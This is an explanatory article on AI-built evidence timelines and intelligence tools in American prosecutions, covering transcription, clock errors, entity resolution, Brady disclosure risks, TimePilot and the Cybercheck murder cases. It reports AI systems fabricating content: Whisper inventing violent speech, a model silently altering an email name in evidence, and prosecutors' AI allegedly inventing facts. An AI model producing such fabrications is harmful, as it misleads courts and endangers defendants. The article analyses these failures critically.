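# AI-built evidence timelines and intelligence analysis in criminal prosecution and legal aid

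## How software builds timelines and links from case evidence

An evidence timeline, or chronology, is a dated list of events in a case, each drawn from one or more items of evidence. Investigators and lawyers have long made timelines by hand, usually alongside link analysis, which connects the people, phones, vehicles, accounts and places that appear in different records. In the last few years they have begun to use software for much of this work, and the newer products rely on large language models, which are trained on text and produce answers word by word. The University of Oxford's *United States of America* (2026), a country page in an atlas of AI in criminal justice, lists such tools on both sides of American cases. Prosecutors in Louisiana and California use NICE Justice to transcribe recordings, read text in images and look for connections, while defence lawyers use JusticeText to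 go through body-camera footage.

The reason is volume. Four officers who spend two hours at one incident come back with eight hours of video. A suspect who waits months in jail for trial may make a recorded phone call every day. Then there are the phones themselves: a terabyte of data on one handset is not unusual, according to Max Dorsey, a South Carolina sheriff who uses a tool named TimePilot and who spoke for The Record's *Law enforcement is using AI to synthesize evidence*. Even collecting the files takes labour. The district attorney's office in Calcasieu Parish, Louisiana, used to receive evidence from a dozen agencies on hard drives and thumb drives and load it by hand, as Route Fifty's *Prosecutors turn to AI for evidence management and analysis* describes. (That article rests mostly on what a vendor and its customers had to say, but nobody seriously disputes the pile of files.)

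### From investigation to trial

A criminal case starts with police gathering material and following leads. A prosecutor, or for some offences the police, then decides whether the material supports a charge. If it does, the prosecution must give the defence relevant material, including material it does not plan to use. This duty is called disclosure, or discovery in the United States. Exculpatory material, which helps the defence or weakens the prosecution's case, matters most to the defendant. American lawyers call it "Brady" material, after *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 Supreme Court decision that obliges prosecutors to share evidence that may show innocence or cast doubt on a witness's truthfulness. The defendant then pleads guilty or goes to trial. A guilty plea usually means that no court tests the timeline, so a mistake not found before the plea will probably never be found.

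Police also hold a good deal of intelligence, which is information they use to direct an investigation or assess a risk. It need not meet the standard for evidence. An anonymous tip is enough reason to investigate someone, but to convict them the prosecution needs material that satisfies the court's rules and that the defence can challenge. Software makes this distinction easy to miss, because a timeline can show a guess about who owns a phone in the same format as a signed witness statement. A lead can then end up in a charging decision without anyone having decided to treat it as evidence.

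### Loading the files

The software works in steps, and each step mostly uses the previous one's output without checking it. Ordinary software does nearly all of the first step, loading the evidence. It unpacks phone extractions, converts video into a playable format, and puts call records from different phone companies into one layout.

Converting phone records into a uniform format can introduce errors even when no AI is involved, as happened in Denmark. *The use of historical call data records as evidence* (Lentz and Sunde, 2021) describes a national police unit that began converting phone companies' records for investigators in 2010. The system sent each converted file on a timer without checking that the conversion had finished, so some files went out with rows missing. The conversion also shifted the mapped positions of phone masts, mostly by about 220 metres. The consultancy Deloitte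 later found that the incoming files used 100 different formats and 30 ways of writing a date, and that one person was responsible for keeping the software up to date with them.

A missing row might have been the one that supported an alibi. Danish authorities set out to review more than 10,000 cases. By February 2020 they had reviewed 213 convictions, and they thought phone data might have influenced the outcome in 38. They found no relevant error in any of the 38, though this was the prosecution's own review. The remedy was simply to check that the raw file and the converted file had the same number of lines. Before 2018 the police units that received the data did not generally do this, because they presumed it was complete.

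Newer systems have the same weakness. Cohen and MacLennan-Brown (2022) warn in *Recovery and Acquisition of Video Evidence*, guidance for British police, that some evidence-management systems process a file during upload or download without the operator seeing it happen.

### Speech and images into text

Speech recognition then turns recordings into text, but body-camera audio is hard to transcribe. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) reports that the microphone often picks up the officer more clearly than the civilian, and that voice-separation software handled two speakers but did poorly once three or more talked over each other. Incidents with that much overlapping speech tend to be the ones people most want to review.

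Transcription accuracy is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. On a body-camera test of 484 words, *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) counted 84 substitutions, 46 deletions and 27 insertions, or 32%. The test covered one system and a few minutes of talk, so the figure is only a rough guide. The same project found that cleaning up the audio with speech-enhancement software made the transcript worse. Errors in small words can also matter, because police radio is full of addresses and times. *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024) lists "two" heard as "twenty" among the most common confusions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser.

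Whisper also invents speech. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, ran more than 13,000 clips through it and found that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. About 38% of the inventions were obviously harmful, for instance because they added violence. In one clip, a speaker says that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and the transcript goes on to mention a "terror knife" and a number of people killed. The clips came from a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder, so the 1% rate may not apply to police audio. Silence seems to be a large part of the problem, though, and a body camera running in a parked car records long stretches without speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a later version of Whisper produced text for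 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that an invented sentence is worse than an error message, since no later step can distinguish it from a real one.

Text recognition converts scans, photographs and handwriting into machine-readable text. If the software misreads a 1 as a 7, it can shift an event on the timeline by six hours or six days.

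### Extracting the events

Once everything is in text, a language model processes it. *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025) lists chat logs, emails and browsing histories as examples of loosely structured material in which these models can find key information. To build a timeline, the model reads a passage and fills in a row with what happened, when, who was involved, and where it appears in the file.

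Older software can do part of this with pattern-matching rules, which find every string shaped like a phone number or a date and do so the same way each time. These rules can't place "he came back about ten minutes after the bus" on a timeline, but a language model can. Doing so takes interpretation, which goes wrong in ways that pattern matching does not. If a witness signed a statement on 14 March about a fight on 9 March, the model may give the fight the wrong date. It may also record an allegation as fact, turning "Danny said that Lee hit him" into an entry that Lee hit Danny.

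Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, built this step for phone databases, using data from a public forensics competition. To make items traceable, they gave each row of data an identifier made of a short digital fingerprint of the device and file, then the table name and row number. For example, 788492af_messages_42 refers to row 42 of one particular messages table. The model proposed 42 items of evidence from 2,000 rows, and 40 were right. The paper also reports that the system missed nothing, but only because its formula assumes that the number of missed items is zero.

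A changed email name in the paper's worked example is more worrying than the two wrong items. The instructions tell the model to correct inconsistencies and clean up garbled values. The raw record has the email name "heisenbergercarro", but the cleaned version has "heisenbergcarro", which is two letters shorter, with a confidence score of 10 out of 10. This may be a typing error in the paper, but if the model made the change, the evidence now points to a different email account.

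### Dates and clocks

Once the model has found the times, ordinary code should put the events in order, because that task requires arithmetic more than language. Working out how to interpret the time each clock recorded is harder.

In an invented case, police find a woman dead at home. A neighbour's doorbell camera shows a man leaving her house at 21:12, and phone company records show an outgoing call from her phone at 20:07. By these timestamps, the call came 65 minutes before the man left, which gave him plenty of time alone with her after anyone last heard from her. But the doorbell clock runs seven minutes fast, so he left at 21:05. The phone company keeps its records in UTC, an hour behind local time, so the call took place at 21:07. Somebody used her phone two minutes after he left, which makes the call exculpatory.

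Both clocks need correcting. If only the time zone is corrected, the timeline places the call at 21:07, still before the departure at 21:12, and a five-minute gap looks much more believable than a 65-minute one.

A model cannot work out the seven-minute clock error from the video file alone if the file contains no clue to the true time. Someone has to compare the camera's clock with a reliable one when collecting the footage. Cohen and MacLennan-Brown tell British police to do this and record the difference. *Best Practices for Data Acquisition from Digital Video Recorders*, from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), gives the same advice to forensic practitioners in the United States. If nobody made the comparison, an analyst can look in the footage for an event whose time is known from another source, such as the arrival of an ambulance that a dispatcher logged. The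 usual check that a file is unaltered does not reveal a wrong clock. It tests what Cohen and MacLennan-Brown call integrity (nobody has changed the data), whereas a wrong clock undermines authenticity (the data is what it is said to be).

Times in phone records are easy to misread. A company may report them in the time zone of the phone, of the switch that handled the call or of a central office, or in UTC, and a single record can mix zones, according to SWGDE's *Recommendations for Historical Cell Site Analysis* (2025). Human experts also make mistakes when converting these times. McFarland's *Distracted Driving* (2024) describes a lawsuit over a road crash in which the plaintiff's expert subtracted six hours from UTC instead of the five required during daylight saving time. This moved a 7:43 p.m. call to 6:43 p.m., about when the crash happened, and the expert concluded that the driver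 had been on her phone. A correct conversion requires the UTC time, the local time zone, the local date and knowledge of whether the place observes daylight saving time.

Even corrected clocks have some error. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how intrusion-detection systems handle time, states that timestamps prove one event came before another only if they differ by more than the two clocks' possible errors added together. In the invented case, the gap is two minutes. If an officer measured the camera's offset to within 30 seconds and the phone company's clock is accurate to within 10, the timestamps prove the order. If the neighbour guessed that the offset was "about seven minutes" and could be off by three, they don't, and the timeline should mark the order as uncertain. A constant clock error doesn't change the order of events on one device, but it can when software merges records from several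 devices, as timeline software is designed to do.

### Names and links

Entity resolution means deciding whether two mentions in the records refer to the same person or thing. For example, an investigator may need to know whether "Mikey" in a text thread is the Michael Torres in the police report, and whether either of them rented the car that an "M. Torres" signed for. Older software compares fields such as phone numbers, birth dates and surname spellings, and adds up a score. A language model can also use context, such as a message in which Mikey complains about his shift at the garage where Torres works. This finds matches that field comparison would miss, but the model also gives plausible reasons for false matches.

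Software can hide a connection by recording one man as two people. Merging two men into one record attributes each man's calls, car and whereabouts to the other, and carries the mistake into everything built on that record. False merges are more likely in large cases because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of names. A file with 500 names has 124,750 pairs, so a method that wrongly joins only one pair in 10,000 would still make about 12 false merges.

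Link analysis then identifies connections, such as who called whom, which phones used the same mast, and whose account paid for the van. Much of this is counting, which older software does well if the identities it is given are correct. In the test by Khatiwala and colleagues, 68 of the 72 connections in the finished graph were correct. The other four were wrong, and in a real case even one such error could lead to an arrest.

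A link to a phone is also weaker than a link to a person. SWGDE cautions that call records do not conclusively show who was using a device and cannot place it at an exact address. A phone can also be active without anyone touching it. After the expert in McFarland's case corrected his time zone, he argued that the driver must have been using her phone because it kept switching between base stations. He later made the same argument because its data traffic went up, but both can happen when no one is using the phone.

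### Questions and summaries

Many tools let an investigator type a question in plain language. The case file is often too big for the model to process at once, so a typical tool splits it into passages, turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks out the passages closest to the question. The model's answer is based only on those passages, so it can leave out important evidence that was worded unexpectedly or that answers a question nobody asked.

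Jumana Musa of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told The Record that an investigator with a theory can ask an AI tool for the gun, the red sweatshirt and the blue car, and the tool will find them even when something else would have changed the case. Keyword search has the same problem, but it returns a list of hits, which looks incomplete in a way that a fluent paragraph doesn't.

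In the last step, the model writes a summary, choosing what to mention and in what order. Tom Bowman, a former public defender, calls this "really just editorializing". A human paralegal makes the same kind of choices, so his complaint does not by itself show that software does it worse. The better products link each entry to the exact page or second of recording that supports it.

### Five kinds of error

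The failures at all these steps come down to five kinds. The examples use the invented case of the doorbell and the phone.

| Error | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The output contains a statement that no source supports | The doorbell transcript includes a threat that nobody spoke |
| Omission | A relevant fact is in the sources and missing from the output | The timeline leaves out the call from the woman's phone |
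| Wrong time or order | A real event has the wrong time or place in the sequence | The call appears 65 minutes before the man leaves |
| Wrong attribution | A real act or statement goes to the wrong person | The man's name appears on a text that his brother sent |
| False link | The output connects people or things that have no such connection | The software merges the man with a stranger of the same name |

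Source links work well against fabrication if reviewers open them and they lead to the original recording. If the software has invented a threat, a reviewer who listens to the recording will hear that nobody spoke. If the link leads to the transcript instead, the reviewer will find the invented sentence there and the entry will appear correct. Clock errors can go unnoticed even when the reviewer checks the original. If a doorbell camera's clock is wrong, the video of a man leaving will show the same wrong time as the timeline, such as 21:12, and seem to confirm it.

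Source links can't reveal omissions, because a missing entry has no link to open. A reviewer could follow every link in the timeline, find them all accurate, and never learn that the woman's phone made a call after the man had gone. To find that out, the reviewer would have to check the original material, either all of it or a sample of what the software passed over. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina who has evaluated one of these products, told The Record that omission was the big structural weakness and that hallucinations were unlikely. He may be right about summaries, but the Whisper results suggest he underestimates the risk of hallucinations in anything that starts as audio.

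Small error rates also add up over a long timeline. Suppose a timeline has 200 entries, each is 98% likely to be right, and the errors are independent. (The 98% is for illustration; measured rates come later.) On average, four entries will be wrong, and the chance that all 200 are right is 0.98^200, or about 2%. For an even chance of a timeline with no errors, each entry would have to be about 99.65% likely to be right. Even 98% is hard to reach, because an entry is right only if every step behind it was, and four steps that each succeed 99.5% of the time give about 98% overall.

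Real errors are correlated, because a single mistake can affect many entries. Failing to convert one phone's time zone shifts every entry from that phone, and wrongly merging two people's records makes everything about both of them unreliable. An average of four wrong entries per timeline could therefore mean that nine timelines in ten have no errors and the tenth has forty, all wrong in the same direction. Forty call times that are all off by exactly an hour are at least easy to correct once someone notices the first.

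## TimePilot and similar tools in American police and prosecutors' offices

TimePilot, a product of the Maryland startup Tranquility AI, performs most of these steps in one place. Police can load phone extractions from Cellebrite, body-camera video and number-plate records from Axon, footage from Ring doorbells, recorded jail calls, payment histories from Venmo and Cash App, and social media data. They can also load tower dumps, which list every device that connected to a cell tower during a given period, so a case file can include records about many people who are not suspects. The company claims that the software can interpret handwriting, at least 120 languages and most slang. The Record compiled this list from the company's website and from officials who use the product, because Tranquility AI did not answer its requests for comment.

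TimePilot users search case files by typing a question or phrase. McCord Larsen, a prosecutor in rural Cassia County, Idaho, had thousands of pictures and pages to search, along with hours of video. He asked about one evidentiary point and got the relevant material in seconds. Sheriff Dorsey in South Carolina also uses TimePilot for summaries, and he checks the source evidence before relying on an answer.

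TimePilot gives advice as well as facts. In a demonstration on the company's website, a user playing a prosecutor in the Boston Marathon bombing case asks which leads about travel to Russia still need following up. The software lists steps that investigators should have taken and reasons why the travel is "particularly significant". A user can check a flight date against the airline's records, but no record or source link would show that the trip was significant. The claim does little harm as a suggestion to a detective, who can follow a lead and drop it. If it appears in a memo about whether to charge someone, the memo contains an argument made by software rather than by a lawyer.

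The demonstration is also a poor test of the product. Language models learn from published text that almost certainly includes a lot about the Boston bombing, so a viewer can't tell whether the lists came from the uploaded files or from news coverage. The company's other showcases, including the Jeffrey Epstein investigation and the murder of Gabby Petito, have the same problem. An unsolved burglary in Chester County would be a harder and more useful test.

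When The Record checked, Tranquility AI's website listed 12 agencies as customers. Most were rural, and the only large one was the Orleans Parish district attorney's office in New Orleans. Some got the software free through grants, and Dorsey got a special price by agreeing to use it on a single case. The number of customers has probably grown since, because the company signed a deal with Carahsoft, a big supplier of technology to government.

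TimePilot is marketed as able to do the work of ten investigators, each paid $60,000 a year, and to clear 50 backlogged cases annually, saving 14,520 hours and $418,846. The dollar figure is the hours multiplied by $28.85, the hourly pay at that salary, so it ignores the price of the software. The hours also equal the work of seven full-time investigators, not ten. Ian Adams, a criminologist who has evaluated the rival product Truleo, thinks such savings never fully materialise because someone still has to do the checking.

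### Truleo, Allometric and NICE Justice

Truleo charges $200 a month per user for a "virtual crime analyst" that writes reports and answers questions about a case. Tejas Shastry, its chief technology officer, told The Record that hundreds of police departments had signed up within months of the launch. At that point, seven jurisdictions, one of them a public defender's office, were trying Allometric's product, AirJustice. Allometric's chief executive, Patrick Robinson, said that prosecutors had already used AirJustice to secure at least one conviction. He also said that the company uses language models from "leading technology companies" rather than training its own. If so, AirJustice's answers may change when a supplier updates a model, and earlier accuracy tests may no longer apply.

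NICE Justice started as a way to store and share digital evidence, and it also analyzes that evidence. The district attorneys of Calcasieu Parish, Louisiana, and Monterey County, California, have used it since December 2024, according to the University of Oxford, and McHenry County, Illinois, is another customer. Its features include object detection, facial recognition and automated case building. It may reach far more offices through a 2024 partnership with Karpel Solutions, which says more than 600 prosecutors' offices use its case-management system. The partnership lets prosecutors pull AI features directly into a case file, so an office could acquire AI evidence search as an add-on to software it already has, without ever deciding whether it wants such a tool.

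None of the three startups explains in detail on its website how the models behind its product were trained. Jumana Musa, of the defence lawyers' association, objects to that secrecy. She points out that outside experts can repeat a fingerprint comparison. Training data would not help a defence lawyer much, though. It would be more useful to know how often the product misses something in a file like the client's, but neither The Record nor Route Fifty reports such a figure for any of the four products.

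### The South Carolina jail calls

TimePilot's maker, Tranquility AI, described the tool's use in a real prosecution in an advertisement published as sponsored content on the website Police1. The advertisement quotes people from the prosecution side but doesn't name them. A reader could check the account against the plea transcript and the disclosure record, and by asking the defence lawyer.

On 19 December 2024, an informant with a hidden camera bought methamphetamine from a man at a gas station in Fort Mill, South Carolina. The recording showed cash changing hands and the man pointing at something out of view, but not the drug. The informant had a long criminal record and pending charges with the same prosecutors' office, so a jury might well have doubted her. While awaiting trial, the defendant made more than 600 calls from jail over three months, totaling hundreds of hours. With 45 days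 left, the prosecutors put the calls into TimePilot and reviewed them in three days.

According to the company, the defendant said in these calls that selling drugs was his profession and explained how he got into it. He said that the money was more addictive than any drug, that dealers get caught when they get greedy, and that he sold to anyone with money, even people he thought might be informants. He also described the gas station sale in detail. TimePilot then found 11 more events that fitted the case. The defendant pleaded guilty just after jury selection, and a member of the prosecution team says the plea "would not have happened without TimePilot".

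Most of those statements show that he was a dealer, and American evidence rules limit how far a prosecutor can use other wrongdoing to argue that someone committed the crime charged. But if the company describes the recording accurately, his description of the sale is strong evidence, and the software found it when the office had little time left to look.

But everything on the list helps the prosecution. Tranquility AI mentions no search for calls that might help the defence. The prosecutors may still have looked for such calls, since the company had little reason to mention that in an advertisement. But they probably didn't listen to most of the calls, because hearing them all in three days would have taken a lot of people. "Hundreds of hours" means at least 200, which would take one person 25 eight-hour days, or a team of eight about three days.

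As an invented example, suppose the man told his sister in one of the calls that the informant owed him $200 and had finally paid it back. That would give the jury an innocent explanation for the cash on the video. But the call might contain no word for a drug, a sale or an informant, so a search for admissions could miss it.

### Salt Lake County and a Texas sentencing

Sim Gill, the district attorney of Salt Lake County, Utah, described a more cautious routine in October 2026 in KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence*. When five officers spend 45 minutes on a call, their cameras produce nearly four hours of video. The software makes searchable transcripts and flags moments that may matter, which a prosecutor then watches. "So now I'm going to go (put) eyes on that myself," Gill said. He added that his office keeps its AI-assisted legal research inside closed systems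 and does not use AI to write court motions or make substantive legal decisions.

A reviewer who watches those moments can catch invented or misheard speech in them, but the rest of the four hours goes unchecked. Searching transcripts also misses anything done without speaking. If an officer's camera shows him silently moving a knife before a colleague photographs the room, the transcript won't include it. Gill said the technology spares him "repetitive, unnecessary work", but nobody can know that a stretch of video was unnecessary without having watched it.

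Gill was hosting a national conference of prosecutors that week, and one of his guests, Mike Holley, gave an example from Montgomery County, Texas. It involved subpoenaed Snapchat records in the punishment phase of a case against a man convicted of sexually abusing children. In that phase, the judge or jury deciding the sentence may consider much more of a person's life than the offence itself. Years of private messages are an obvious place to look for material that makes a defendant seem worse, but they are just as likely to contain material in his favour, which the prosecution also has a duty to disclose.

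### What the Brady duty covers

*Brady v. Maryland* was a dispute about punishment. John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery that ended in a killing, but said his companion was the killer. Prosecutors did not give Brady's lawyer a statement in which the companion admitted the killing. The Supreme Court ruled that withholding favourable evidence violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecutor meant no harm. The court later explained that evidence is "material" if there is a reasonable probability that it would have changed the result. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), it held that prosecutors must find out about favourable evidence known to the police.

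This rule is hard to apply to a recording that nobody has played, because the office has it but no one there knows what is on it. Prosecutors often respond by handing over the whole set, and courts have usually accepted that as disclosure. The defence lawyer then has the same 45 days to review 600 calls, quite possibly without software, though some public defenders now have JusticeText. As a result, both offices can have the favourable call without either side hearing it.

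A guilty plea makes its discovery even less likely. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that before a defendant pleads guilty, the Constitution does not require prosecutors to hand over evidence that only undermines a witness's credibility. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether prosecutors must disclose evidence of innocence at that stage. A defendant may therefore have to decide on a plea without seeing evidence that he would have received before a trial.

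After the plea, nobody has much reason to go back to the recordings. Withheld evidence tends to come to light when a later lawyer finds a trace of it, such as a detective's note or a lab request. An item that the software never returned leaves no such trace, because nobody on the prosecution side knew about it. Musa expects violations of the Brady rule to become more common and much harder to detect with these tools, and the second part of that prediction seems to me nearly certain.

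 The first half depends on how much evidence offices reviewed before.

### What nobody asked for

Musa's example of the gun, the red sweatshirt and the blue car covers both the failure to ask for evidence that would change the case and the software's failure to find it when someone does ask.

It helps to ask a second question from the other side's point of view. In InForney's *AI and Criminal Cases*, a rather promotional interview, Robert Guest, a Texas defence lawyer and former prosecutor, says he has a language model search body-camera transcripts for every time an officer says "I don't smell alcohol". A prosecutor with a drink-driving case could run the same search in a minute. But this only works for defences that somebody can think of. People who listen to a whole recording for one purpose sometimes notice something else, and they lose that chance if they only run a search.

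The second failure, missing relevant items, is harder to notice. Police in Galveston, Texas, are trying out a similar product, Veritone Investigate, on four unsolved homicides. In FOX 26 Houston's *Galveston police turn to AI to help crack decades-old cold cases*, Sergeant Derek Gaspard gives the example of asking for every detective who worked a case, which would otherwise take him two months of reading. If the software lists 14 of 16 detectives, the list still looks complete. A user can't work out a search's recall, the share of relevant items it finds, from the results alone, because they don't show how many items were missed.

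Police in Galveston must independently verify every lead that the software flags, which leaves the unflagged material unchecked. Checking a random sample of that material would show roughly how often a tool misses things, but it is a poor way to find one particular item. If TimePilot flagged 40 of 600 calls and one of the other 560 would help the defence, a prosecutor who listened to 50 of those 560 at random would have about a 9% chance of hearing it. She would have to listen to 280 for an even chance.

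Tom Bowman, the former public defender, worries more about the people using these tools than about the search. He says the offices most likely to buy them are overworked and have the least time to check the output. He adds that both the prosecutor and the defence lawyer may reach court without having had a proper chance to review the case. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, warns in Police1's *AI can write the police report* that officers may stop reading AI drafts closely after dozens of accurate ones.

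### The reply from vendors and prosecutors

The companies answer that the law has not changed. Robinson of Allometric told The Record that attorneys "remain ultimately responsible" for identifying and disclosing exculpatory evidence. Shastry of Truleo said that investigators decide how to use the summaries, and Tranquility AI says on its blog that human oversight should be central to the process. These statements correctly identify who is responsible for a mistake, but they don't give that person any way to know about a call that the software passed over. They are also hard to reconcile with the rest of Tranquility AI's marketing, in which the company promises to cut plea negotiations from 30 days to three and urges prosecutors to "get the pleas".

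Some tools are designed to spare people from viewing the original evidence. The makers of ShieldView, a Utah product for child-exploitation cases, say in KSL's *2 Utah dads create tech to protect children* that investigators need not examine every item themselves. Looking at images of child abuse for years harms people, so a rule that someone must always view everything would also do harm.

Prosecutors' better argument is that offices never fully reviewed their evidence the old way. An elected prosecutor from west Texas writes in National Law Review's *Prosecutors Urgently Need AI Expertise, Guidance, and Tools* (2026) that AI can make the difference between success and failure for an overextended office. Rod Guy, a vice president at NICE, told Route Fifty that one police agency had held a video for years without being able to play it, and made progress on an old homicide once it could. In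 Tennessee, the Shelby County District Attorney's Office presents its own tool, Foltrigg.ai, as a step towards careful review of every piece of evidence.

Whether this argument holds depends on what people would do without the software. In a small drug case with 600 jail calls, someone would probably listen to a few dozen and stop. TimePilot can then lead people to listen to more of the calls, including those that help the defendant, if anyone searches for them. In a homicide with four hours of body-camera video, a prosecutor can watch all of it, and relying on a search instead makes the review worse. The same product could therefore improve disclosure in one case and damage it in another. Adams, who is optimistic about these tools, still wants "a lot more evidence" before he trusts them.

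### Challenges in court

Truleo came up in an Arizona court in November 2026, over report writing rather than evidence search. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that Commissioner Daniel Fenzel of the Maricopa County Superior Court released a drink-driving suspect because he could not tell how much of the arresting trooper's statement the software had written. According to a note on the statement, all the facts came from the officer's account, but the trooper had not attached that account, so the commissioner had nothing to compare the statement with.

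In a second case, Fenzel gave limited weight to a narrative that an officer had drafted with Axon's Draft One. He still found probable cause for the misdemeanour charges, but rejected the felony charge because the facts in the report did not support it. These are one judicial officer's views at an early stage of two cases, and the police department in the second case knows of no colleague of his who has ruled the same way. The county attorney's office has sent police a model disclosure statement but admits that it has no definitive answer on what judges want.

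Prosecutors in Nevada County, California, are accused of using generative AI that fabricated facts, which then ended up in criminal cases. A court-appointed referee is involved, according to CBS News' *Nevada County DA faces scrutiny after prosecutors allegedly used generative AI*. The district attorney has declined to discuss the substance of the allegation but says the office has taken corrective measures.

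In all these disputes, someone filed text written partly by AI, and a judge could read it. Evidence search usually produces nothing that is shown to the court. A prosecutor who finds a jail call with TimePilot plays the jury the call itself. Cybercheck, which is said to link people's online traces to crime scenes, does produce a report, and its founder has had to testify about its accuracy. To argue that TimePilot missed something, a defence lawyer would first have to learn that prosecutors had used it, and would then need a record of their queries and the results. Experts told The Record that judges and juries may never find out that it was used.

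## Cybercheck's location claims in murder prosecutions

A Cybercheck report places a person's online profile near a crime scene at a particular time. Jurors can't check the claim, so they have to rely on Adam Mosher, who created the software and heads Global Intelligence, the Canadian company that sells it.

By 2023, police and prosecutors at nearly 300 agencies in 40 states had used Cybercheck in nearly 8,000 cases, according to NBC News figures repeated in The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool*. Many of those cases probably never got beyond a lead, so the number of defendants who faced a Cybercheck report in court is probably much smaller.

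### How Cybercheck is supposed to work

Global Intelligence describes its product, Cybercheck, as open-source intelligence, which usually means information anyone can collect without a warrant, such as public social media posts. The company claims to gather and correlate data from the "surface, deep, and dark web", which would include pages that search engines don't index and sites that need special software to visit. A Cybercheck sales page, *Identify the Unidentifiable*, offers to find a suspect's "CyberDNA".

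Mosher gave a more useful explanation at the murder trial of Adarus Black in Akron, Ohio. The Ohio Court of Appeals summarises his testimony in *State v. Black* (2024). Cybercheck first builds a "cyber profile" of a person from identifiers such as email addresses and social media accounts. Smartphone apps constantly look for open wireless networks and try to connect to them, and the equipment behind those networks has a physical location. Cybercheck combines the attempted connections with the profile to work out where the person was. Mosher said this didn't require subscriber information from a phone company, so it worked on prepaid phones too.

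Phones do search for wireless networks, but home routers don't normally publish lists of passing phones, so it is unclear how a record of the search would get from a router in somebody's house to Global Intelligence. A phone looking for Wi-Fi also broadcasts a hardware address, not its owner's email address, and most recent phones use a random hardware address to prevent this kind of tracking.

App makers collect and sell phone location data, and a company could match some of it to named people. But if Cybercheck relied on this commercial data, Mosher could have named the seller. Even a genuine record of a phone contacting a router would show only that the phone was within range, which can be 100 feet or more outdoors.

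Police had good reason to want such a product. They could ask Google which users' phones had been near a crime until Google began moving location histories onto the phones. A promotional article on Police1 told officers that they could no longer "poll" an area for Google users, and presented Cybercheck as another way to get similar information.

### The conviction of Adarus Black

The victim in Black's case was an 18-year-old woman who was driving her grandmother home from the bank. Someone in a black Camaro fired at their car at a red light in Akron, killing the 18-year-old. Police identified the Camaro's driver, whom the court calls J.B., but he died before the trial. Prosecutors argued that Black, who shared a half-sister with J.B., had fired from the passenger seat.

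Witnesses placed the two men at a birthday party that day. They left together to buy a T-shirt and came back together, and the shooting happened while they were away. Cameras recorded J.B. at the shop and followed the Camaro for much of its route. But no witness saw Black in the car and no camera recorded him there. Police didn't find DNA in the car from Black or anyone else, including J.B.

Mosher's report filled that gap by placing the two men's profiles together at the party, then near the intersection at the time of the shooting, then back at the party. Mosher told the jury that Cybercheck could place Black within a few feet of the scene with more than 90% accuracy, according to The Week's summary of Business Insider's reporting.

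The report did agree with the video about J.B.'s car. The match would be impressive if Mosher hadn't known where and when the shooting took place, but the court did not record what police had told him. There was also a dispute over Black's phone. His half-sister testified that he didn't have one of his own. Police gave Mosher several numbers they had linked to Black, including the number of a phone he was carrying when they arrested him in Georgia after a search of about 19 months. That is weak evidence that he had the phone in Akron on the day of the shooting.

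The jury convicted Black, and the judge sentenced him to 18 years to life. His lawyer had not objected to Mosher's testimony at trial, so on appeal Black had to show that the testimony had changed the verdict. In March 2024 the Ohio Court of Appeals ruled that he had not shown this. The judges assumed "without deciding" that the testimony was improper and found enough other evidence to support the verdict, including Black's flight, the false identity card he was carrying and his remark on arrest that he was glad it was over.

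The other evidence may well have been enough for a reasonable jury, but jurors told Business Insider that they would not have convicted Black without Mosher and his report. Appeal courts work from the trial record and generally don't consider what jurors say later about their deliberations, so these statements could not have helped Black much.

### Excluding the evidence in New York

A New York judge barred Cybercheck evidence in 2023 because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted, NBC News reported. New York courts ask whether scientists in the relevant field generally accept a technique, the test set by the 1923 case *Frye v. United States*. Ohio courts consider reliability more broadly, including whether anyone has tested the method, how often it goes wrong and whether other experts have reviewed it. Under both approaches, the side offering the evidence must show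 that it meets the test. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply a similar test to machine output offered without an expert. A defence lawyer can therefore get the evidence excluded without seeing the software, because a company that keeps its method secret makes it hard for prosecutors to show that the method works.

That protection comes late for someone police have already arrested. *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police* (Gomez, 2024) reported that New York State Police had cited Cybercheck in their 2023 criminal complaint accusing Edward Holley of murdering his former girlfriend, Megan McDonald, in 2003. Holley's lawyer, Paul Weber, said that five minutes of internet research would have shown police that the product was questionable.

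Prosecutors also had DNA evidence, which Holley asked the court to exclude or examine in a separate hearing. The Orange County Court's ruling on that request, *People v. Holley*, gives a trial date of 3 March 2025. A case can continue on other evidence whatever happens to the Cybercheck report, but that doesn't make the report a sound basis for an arrest.

### The Rankin case and the secret method

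Prosecutors charged Javion Rankin with aggravated murder in 2021, and in May 2023 they gave him a Cybercheck report that placed his profile near the scene. In June, his lawyers in Akron asked for the software, the algorithms, the sources Mosher had used and the data behind the report's "accuracy and strength values". They also asked for a list of the cases in which Mosher had testified as an expert.

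The judge ordered prosecutors to hand over the software and methods "forthwith". They replied that they had provided or would provide everything except the algorithms, which they said they didn't have and couldn't get. They argued that Rankin's expert could challenge the report without the algorithms. On 21 June 2023 the judge excluded the evidence. Rankin was then released, according to *Cybercheck Tool Allegedly Provides Questionable Evidence in Murder Trials*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI.

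In September 2024, the Ohio Court of Appeals reversed this exclusion in *State v. Rankin* and sent the case back, although press accounts often cite the exclusion as a defeat for Cybercheck. The trial judge had tried to reproduce Cybercheck's results herself with Google searches and had put images from them in her order. Judges may not investigate the facts of a case on their own, and the appeals court found that her research had influenced her decision.

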